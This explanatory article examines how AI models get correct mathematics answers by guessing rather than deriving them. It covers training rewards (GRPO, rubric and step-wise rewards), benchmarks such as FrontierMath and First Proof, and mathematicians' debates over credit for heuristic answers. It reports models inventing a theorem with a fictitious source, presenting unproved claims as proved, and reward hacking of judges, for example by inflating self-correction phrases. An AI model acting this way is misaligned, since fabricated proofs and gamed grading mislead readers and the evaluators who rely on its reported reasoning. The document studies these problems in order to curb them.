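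Garre and colleagues ran seven models 100 times on each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 6%, so guesses by those models rarely succeeded, but stronger models have appeared since. In one failed attempt at the sample problem, a model invented a classification theorem, attributed it to a fictitious source and answered 2²⁹⁹. The attempt failed final-answer grading only because the false theorem led to a wrong number.

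### What a strong heuristic solver can still do

A solver can still guess the right object and check that it fits the conditions. One public FrontierMath problem asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also be odd and monic, with real coefficients and a linear coefficient of −19. The answer is p(19), a 25-digit number.

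A solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials split in this way can rescale the degree-19 one to meet the other conditions, confirm that the curve has ten pieces, and submit the right number. The solver can skip the proof that no other polynomial qualifies, which makes up most of the published solution, and changing the size of the answer would not prevent this.

The problem about powers of 2 and 3 has a similar weakness. A solver can compare the obvious guess with a count over a million primes, look for the missing relations and correct the formula. The published solution guarantees the seven decimals by proving a bound on the error from cutting off an infinite sum, but a solver can skip the proof and add terms until the digits stop changing. In the third revision of the curve problem, a solver may likewise apply Weil's theorem without checking its conditions.

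Resistance also depends on the solver's computing power and skill. A better program may handle a field too large for a simple one, so a writer needs to repeat the tests when new models appear.

Another approach is to ask for something hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes unsolved problems that ask for a precisely specified object that a program can verify but a brute-force search can't feasibly find. If the problem concerns every positive integer, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and tests it on integers too large for a search and for which nobody knows a construction. A solver may still find such an algorithm heuristically, and success on the test integers is strong evidence, but not proof, that it works in general. This format also favours concrete problems over work such as building a theory.

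A problem that asks for a Lean proof has no final answer to guess. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on FrontierMath Erdős with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, but the gap doesn't measure how much guessing contributed to that score, because the Erdős problems, unlike those in Tier 4, were unsolved.

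## Training models to derive answers instead of guessing them

A well-designed problem can make a particular guess fail, but it doesn't change a model's tendency to guess. Part of that tendency may come from reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model try each problem several times and reward the attempts that pass final-answer grading. A correct guess therefore gets the same reward as a derivation. Ren and colleagues suggest that this reward may encourage solution hacking.

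### What a correct guess earns

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, scores each attempt at a problem relative to a group of attempts at the same problem. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

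Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets four right, three by derivation and one by guessing. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. The guess then scores +1, the same as the three derivations. If all eight answers are right, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing more from the problem, even if some of its reasoning is invalid.

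Now suppose the model can choose a strategy. Its attempts at a derivation succeed 60% of the time and otherwise end in a wrong answer, while its informed guesses are right 80% of the time. These are the expected rewards under three rules:

| Strategy | Final-answer reward | Abstaining earns 0 | Abstaining and unproved right answers earn 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
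| Abstain | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, a model that abstains is scored the same as one that answers wrongly, because it gives no answer to match. Removing the penalty for abstaining deters only guesses that are right less than half the time. Deriving the answer becomes the best strategy only when unproved answers are no longer rewarded, and even then abstaining would be better if derivations succeeded less than half the time.

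The last rule needs a judge that can detect unproved answers. If the judge catches a share d of the correct guesses, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.8d, so the judge must catch more than half of them for deriving to earn more. It must also avoid flagging valid derivations. Ren and colleagues' panel missed 39% of hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. At those error rates, guessing would still earn slightly more than deriving, 0.11 against 0.10.

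### Evidence that final-answer training improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that final-answer rewards still improve reasoning. Their paper, first released in June 2025, responds to experiments in which a base model without this training, given enough attempts, solved as many problems as the trained version. Those results suggested that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

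Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's correct answers came from incorrect reasoning. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K), the chance that K attempts picked at random from the G include at least one of the D.

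One comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after final-answer training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions also showed no clear gain at large K.

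A model with 8 billion parameters judged each piece of reasoning three times, but it may have made the same mistakes each time. With 1,024 attempts at a problem, one wrong acceptance is enough to count the problem as solved. Wen and colleagues therefore checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed that the critical errors it had found were real.

Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, β the chance when it is flawed, p the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups of attempts, the average GRPO score is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning. They also give a theorem that correct reasoning becomes more common if α is greater than β.

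That conclusion depends on what training can change. Suppose the model in the table guesses half the time and tries to derive the answer the other half. Then 30% of its attempts have correct reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the other 70% have flawed reasoning and reach it 57% of the time. The theorem's condition holds, and correct reasoning scores 0.65 on average, against −0.28 for flawed reasoning. But guesses average 0.22 and attempted derivations −0.22. If training can change how often the model guesses but not how often its derivations succeed, the model learns to guess more. Wen and colleagues warn that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when their assumption fails, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new problems.

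In their own training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose, but stalled on problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the median share on these problems was about 0.7. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found a similar level in a 7-billion-parameter model, where about 30% of correct answers had flawed reasoning throughout training.

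A model's reasoning can improve even if its false-positive rate stays constant. If answer accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of correct answers still have flawed derivations, proof accuracy rises from 14% to 42%. The model derives more answers, but a reader has no more reason to trust the derivation behind any particular correct answer.

### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model uses its written reasoning and whether a reader can follow that reasoning to the answer. They trained small models on each of 40 tasks separately, mostly puzzles and short calculations, and measured both.

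Causal importance is tested by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and making the model answer immediately. The measure is the average difference between the probability of the model's final answer at these points and its probability after the full reasoning. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without most of the reasoning. In the sufficiency test, GPT-4o-mini receives the reasoning with the stated answer removed and tries to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer.

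In a model with 3 billion parameters, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than one trained with reasoning. Where at least one measure stayed high, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Another small model's reasoning for a number puzzle shrank to the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

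On the hardest level of the contest mathematics benchmark MATH, however, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The declines came mainly from tasks that the models could learn without written reasoning, so the conflict with Wen and colleagues is smaller than the papers' titles suggest.

Neither measurement tests whether the reasoning is valid. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. In a trace from the end of training, when its reasoning is longer, the model mistakes the region for a triangle with corners (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle also has an area of 4.5, so the model's final answer is correct.

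Yu and colleagues raised causal importance and sufficiency on eight tasks where both measures had been near zero. They first trained the model on 64 worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, then used reinforcement learning, after which causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, with similar accuracy.

### Penalising flawed solutions

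Ding and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer earns 0 instead of 1 if a judge flags its reasoning as flawed. A wrong answer earns −1. The judge is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to locate the first error in a solution.

Because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, the effect of this reward changes during training. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two are right but flawed, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the flawed solutions. Later, if five are valid, two flawed and one wrong, the average is 0.5, so training discourages the flawed ones. Ding and colleagues wanted this change because flawed solutions seem to help a model make progress before it can produce complete ones. Their method improved accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and lowered the share of flawed solutions, while adding less than 20% to training time.

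### Rewards for the required steps

A rubric reward scores a solution against a list of requirements written for that problem. For example, a rubric for the 2025 Olympiad tiling problem could require a construction with 2112 tiles and a proof that fewer are not enough. A solution that only extends a formula from small grids would then lose most of its reward.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, used this method to reduce Miracle Steps, their term for sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation. When they asked a model for answers without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. This suggests that the model often recalls the answer, though they note that the link to memorisation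 is only a correlation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and scored sample solutions, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores. Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of another model of that size on about 9,000 problems. One copy received the rubric score as its reward, and the other received 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They counted these types of false positive in the two models' solutions:

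| Fault in a solution with the right answer | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions of an operation not checked | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

An example of the last type is answering x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make small mistakes.

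The rubric reward also improved answer accuracy on all four benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between this share and ordinary pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, implying that pass@1024 rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also verified the solutions, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned to produce solutions that pass Gemini's checks. However, Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with human labels and found no sign of bias toward that model.

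### Rewards for individual steps

A single score for a whole solution still rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in solutions by a model with 8 billion parameters. Of the 1,928 steps in solutions with correct answers, 350 (18.2%) were wrong, and 194 of the 388 solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

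In this method, a judge links each rubric item to one step. Some items reward standard reasoning or an extra check, and others penalise known errors. For example, the algorithm compares the score for step 3 with the scores for step 3 in other attempts at the same problem. It applies the result only to the text of that step and adds the usual score for the final answer.

| Reward | Average accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
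|---|---|---|
| Final answer (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for individual steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, all 14 correct answers from the step-wise model had entirely correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 under the whole-solution rubric. Finding no false positives in 14 solutions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

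### How models exploit a judge

A model can raise its score by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. If the judge favours long answers or statements that the solution is correct, training can make these more common without improving the mathematics.

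When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model skipped uncertain steps, which made the gaps in its reasoning worse. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, whole-solution rubrics rewarded visible self-correction, and the average number of self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per response. Their step-wise method reduced that average to 14.8 and cut the share of responses that looped from 48.1% to 26.5%. The untrained model looped in 56.8% of responses, so the rubric reward can't be the only cause of looping.

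Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the problem in medicine and science. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all wrongly credited items, the judge had accepted something the response only implied or left out, a mistake that would hide a missing step in a mathematical proof.

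A good judge can't make up for a rubric that omits important faults. With the stronger judge, models applying the rubric preferred the trained medical model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. A mathematics rubric with the same imbalance would reward a solution for mentioning each required step, even if the step was wrong.

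*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same items every time. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 7% on research questions and 3% on medical ones. Another precaution is to limit the judge's influence. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a process judge helped choose which solutions a mathematics model learned from, and accuracy rose and then fell as the judge chose from larger pools.

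### Results from small models

Yu and colleagues measured the fall in Miracle Steps in a model with 4 billion parameters, and the largest model they trained has 7 billion. *Rubric Dropout* covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, but not on mathematics. The main results of Wen, Ding, Xie and their colleagues extend to 32 billion, which is still small compared with leading models. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in wrongly credited items at 7, 14 and 32 billion, but only in medicine.

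Larger models also produce false positives, although that doesn't show they respond to these rewards in the same way. Mang and colleagues gave leading models 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies proof-based rewards to a much larger model. A verifier scores the model's proofs, and a second check tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The training also rewards the model for finding and fixing faults in its own proof before submitting it. The model performed strongly in competition mathematics, which suggests that rewards for complete proofs can work beyond small models.

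## Deciding how much credit a heuristic answer deserves

A training reward determines how much credit a model gets for a correct answer without a proof. Mathematicians have long argued about how much credit such answers deserve in their own work, and their arguments also apply to grading or using a model's solutions.

### Finding the right statement

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), George Pólya separated the reasoning that proves a theorem from the plausible reasoning that leads a mathematician to it. One of his examples is Leonhard Euler's value for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Euler began with the series sin(x)/x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, which is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. He factored it as if it were a polynomial with those roots:

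sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Comparing the coefficients of x² on the two sides gives π²/6 for the sum.

The factoring step is unsafe because sin(x)/x is not a polynomial. Multiplying it by e^(x²) keeps the same roots but changes the coefficient of x² to 5/6. The same argument would then give −5π²/6 for a sum of positive terms. Euler had no proof at first, but he had good evidence. His value matched decimals he had already computed, and the same method gave the known value π/4 for 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …. Pólya's rule is that a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true, especially if that consequence would otherwise be surprising. Euler proved the result some years later, and he knew what to prove because he had already guessed the answer.

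Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey made a similar case in *Mathematics by Experiment* (2004). They list several uses for computation short of proof, including refuting conjectures, deciding whether a possible result deserves a formal proof, and suggesting how to prove it. A numerical search found the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula for π before it was proved, which shows how much a solver can gain from knowing the statement to be proved.

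Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), Zeilberger predicted that complete certainty would become so expensive that mathematicians would often accept less and state how much complete certainty would cost. He imagined a future abstract reporting that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) is true with probability above 0.99999, and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion.

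In some problems, such a probability has an exact meaning. Suppose two polynomials in one variable have degree at most 1000, and we evaluate both at an integer picked at random from a set of a billion. If the polynomials differ, they agree at no more than 1000 integers, so the chance of missing the difference is at most one in a million. Testing a second random integer lowers that chance to at most one in a trillion. Nobody has a bound like this for a formula extrapolated from a few small grids. George Andrews, an expert on the identities Zeilberger had in mind, objected in 1994 that Zeilberger had no example of an important identity too complicated for his own algorithms to prove.

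### The trouble with building on unproved steps

Later results depend on earlier ones, so small risks of error add up. If an argument uses 20 independent heuristic results, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn argued in a 1993 article that "theoretical mathematics", their name for speculative work without proofs, leaves other researchers unable to tell which parts are reliable. They added that if the person who announced a result has already received full credit, others have little reason to do the slow work of proving it, and the area may stall. One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston's theorem on the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. He had not published a full proof of it.

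Jaffe and Quinn were willing to allow speculation, but they asked authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They also wanted to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof.

Labels like these depend on the solver identifying which steps are unproved. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* examines eight attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small 2025 model, at questions from the first First Proof batch. Every attempt contained an important claim with no justification. One question asks whether a random field and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events, and the correct answer is no. In one attempt, the model answered yes by reasoning validly from a false claim that the field is equivalent to a simpler Gaussian one, which it called a "fundamental result". An automatic search for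 phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by a model's assessment of each, caught the problem in only four of the eight attempts. In the others, the model had mostly applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions failed, without using any such phrase.

Stronger models have made similar mistakes. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI solutions tended to treat the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. A reader who judged these solutions by their general level of care would trust them too much.

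In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) object to giving credit for answers alone. They argue that a model can find the right answer by recognising a pattern or enumerating cases, and that most practical uses of language models in mathematics need proofs or explanations. They have since softened this position in practice by including the final-answer benchmark ArXivMath in MathArena's current suite. Dekoninck and colleagues say that ArXivMath gives a strong signal of research-level reasoning, even though it can't measure the ability to write complete proofs.

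### Thurston's reply

Thurston answered Jaffe and Quinn in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the debate over who deserves credit for theorems missed the purpose of mathematics, which is to help people understand it. Early in his career he had proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. He blamed this partly on his write-ups, which were hard for outsiders to learn from. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he therefore put more effort into teaching others how he thought about them.

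On this view, a heuristic argument can deserve more credit than a proof. Euler's factoring explains why π appears in his sum, while a proof that nobody can follow may explain nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a current example, GPT-6 Astra's Lean solutions to five Erdős problems, which are certainly correct but which mathematicians do not yet properly understand. While trying to understand one, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

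### Where the sides part

Pólya can agree with Jaffe and Quinn that an openly labelled guess is useful, though they may still disagree about how much credit to leave for the eventual proof. An unlabelled guess is much harder to defend, because a reader may build on it without knowing the risk.

Even an honest label is useful only if the solver can tell good guesses from bad ones. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and labels all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones as guesses. A reader can rely on every unlabelled answer, and half the guesses are right. If the model labels all 100 answers as guesses, the reader can't use the label to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

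The third First Proof batch, in October 2026, tested this kind of judgement by giving wrong solutions negative scores. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Siege, a system that Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems and got three right. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten and got seven right. Siege was more selective, but its submissions were no more reliable than Astra's. Ten problems are too few to show much, though, and the two systems use different models.

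The sides also disagree about whether a right answer predicts the ability to prove it. If models that find right answers can usually prove them too, a right answer is good evidence of ability even without a proof.

### First Proof

First Proof asks for full proofs of statements that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment without official grades. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that, for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. In the organisers' own tests, according to The Sociable, only two of the models' ten proofs were correct. These results can't support a comparison between models.

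For the next two batches, the organisers ran the systems themselves and about 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions.

| Batch | Longest human proof | OpenAI model run directly | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 8 pages | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The June scores depend on a few borderline verdicts, and Scientific American gives them as four to five and six to seven. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics in which several models check and extend one another's work, did best both times. First Proof (2026) puts the cost of ProofCouncil's October run at $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. More checking can thus turn some failed attempts into proofs, but it costs more.

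One June problem shows how much harder it can be to prove an answer than to find a plausible one. Take any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and switch each one on independently with probability p. For which p is the total weight switched on at least p, with probability at least p? Three equal weights rule out p = 0.4, because at least two must be on for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 0.352. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, suspect that the inequality holds whenever p is at most 1/3. They proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they think that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been only partly solved in almost 40 years.

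A solver could guess the threshold of 1/3 from an afternoon of computation and still have nearly all the work left. ProofCouncil's solution proved that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k for k at least 6. The referees asked only for minor revisions.

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote another June problem, predicted a smaller gap. They estimated beforehand that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer was yes and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of verifying clearly and correctly that the map worked.

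### The same model on four benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra's 42 correct answers to 43 problems leave FrontierMath Tier 4 with almost no room to measure progress. The same model's results on three benchmarks that require proofs range from nearly perfect to nearly zero:

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Problems | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Right final answer | Research-style, with known answers | 98% |
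| ProofBench | Lean proof | Easy enough for four systems to score 100% | 99% |
| First Proof, third batch | Proof that experts accept | Solved but unpublished | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean proof or disproof | Open in August 2026 | 3% |

Problem difficulty also affects scores, so the difference between 98% and 3% can't simply be attributed to guessing. GPT-6 Astra scores 96 points higher on *ProofBench* (Vals AI, 2026) than on FrontierMath Erdős, although both require Lean proofs. The proof requirement can't explain that gap, so difficulty must account for most of it. Bloom chose Erdős problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

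The tests also differ in size and conditions. First Proof has only ten problems, so the 95% interval for the score runs from about 40% to 89%. On FrontierMath Erdős, each model had only one attempt per problem. A model could also find a correct argument but use up its budget while writing it in Lean, so the score may understate the model's mathematical ability.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra later solved five of the 68 Erdős problems in at least one attempt when they allowed more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. By 29 October 2026, their benchmark page listed 17 as solved, counting solutions from anyone, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. Neither count is comparable with the original 3%, because the attempts followed different rules.

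Comparing several models on the same pair of tests gives better evidence about prediction, since the difference in difficulty is then the same for all of them. Dekoninck and colleagues report these scores for September 2026:

| Model | ArXivMath: final answers | ArXivLean: Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 47.2% |
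| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 17.0% |

The weakest model at finding answers is also the weakest at proving, but the top three rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tasks. A lead of a few points on a final-answer benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which strong model to ask for a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus leads on Lean because it is better at coding, in which case the reversal may be weak evidence about proofs in ordinary language. They also find a correlation of 0.95 between scores on ArXivMath and Tier 4 across 28 models, but both tests grade only answers.

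Neither table shows how often a model can prove the answers it finds. To measure that, graders need to check both the answer and the proof for the same problem, as the judges of the Open Proof Corpus did for contest problems.

### Scoring answer, derivation and disclosure separately

A single score isn't enough for both a reader who wants a lead to follow and one who needs a theorem to build on, so the scheme below gives three scores without adding them up.

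| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Not used | Wrong or missing |
| Derivation | Establishes everything the answer needs | Establishes at least one required part | Establishes no required part |
| Disclosure | Marks each unproved claim where it is used | Gives only a general warning | Presents an unproved claim as proved |

If a solution fits more than one description of disclosure, it gets the lowest of the matching scores. A complete derivation gets full marks in that row because it has nothing to disclose. The grader should also list the unproved claims, because "partial" covers everything from a barely started proof to a nearly finished one.

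Only the finished parts of a solution count towards the derivation. *PACE* (2026), which presents an AI system for proving research results, explains why a benchmark should report these parts separately from partial credit. A solution that earns half marks on every claim in a proof has a partial-credit score of 50 out of 100 but has completed 0% of the proof.

A general warning gets only partial credit because a model can attach one to everything, as the model in Naskręcki's study did. The scores stay separate because, if disclosure counted towards a total, a model could earn a respectable mark without doing any mathematics. BrokenArXiv, for example, gives a response three points for identifying a false statement as false and two for admitting that it has no proof. A model that always declines therefore scores 66.7%, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that no open model did better.

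Other evaluators already score some of these qualities separately. Referees for First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution independently. GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, a gap that a combined score would have hidden.

Two solutions to the 2025 Olympiad tiling problem, whose answer is 2112, could both give an explicit tiling with 2112 tiles. Such a tiling proves that 2112 tiles are enough.

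- Solution A lists the exact minimums for grids up to 9 × 9, notes that they fit n − 3 + ⌈2√n⌉, and says: "I conjecture that 2112 is optimal, but I cannot prove that fewer tiles are impossible."
- Solution B, modelled on Gemini 3 Pro's attempt, gives a rule for choosing 2112 cells so that no tile can cover two of them. It reports that the rule worked on 98 of 100 random arrangements of a smaller grid and concludes: "This proves the lower bound."

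| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Full | Full |
| Derivation | Partial: the lower bound is missing | Partial: the lower bound is unproved |
| Disclosure | Full | None |

Final-answer grading would give both solutions full marks. A strict proof grader would fail both, and so would the more lenient of the two standards in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Under that standard, A fails because it doesn't attempt a required part of the proof, and B fails because its rule didn't work for two arrangements and has to change.

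B is the better starting point for a proof, since choosing cells that no tile can share does lead to one. But a reader who trusts B will think the work is finished, while A makes clear exactly what is left to prove. If someone later proves the lower bound, Jaffe and Quinn would give that person a major share of the credit, and A's open label would make the reason clear.
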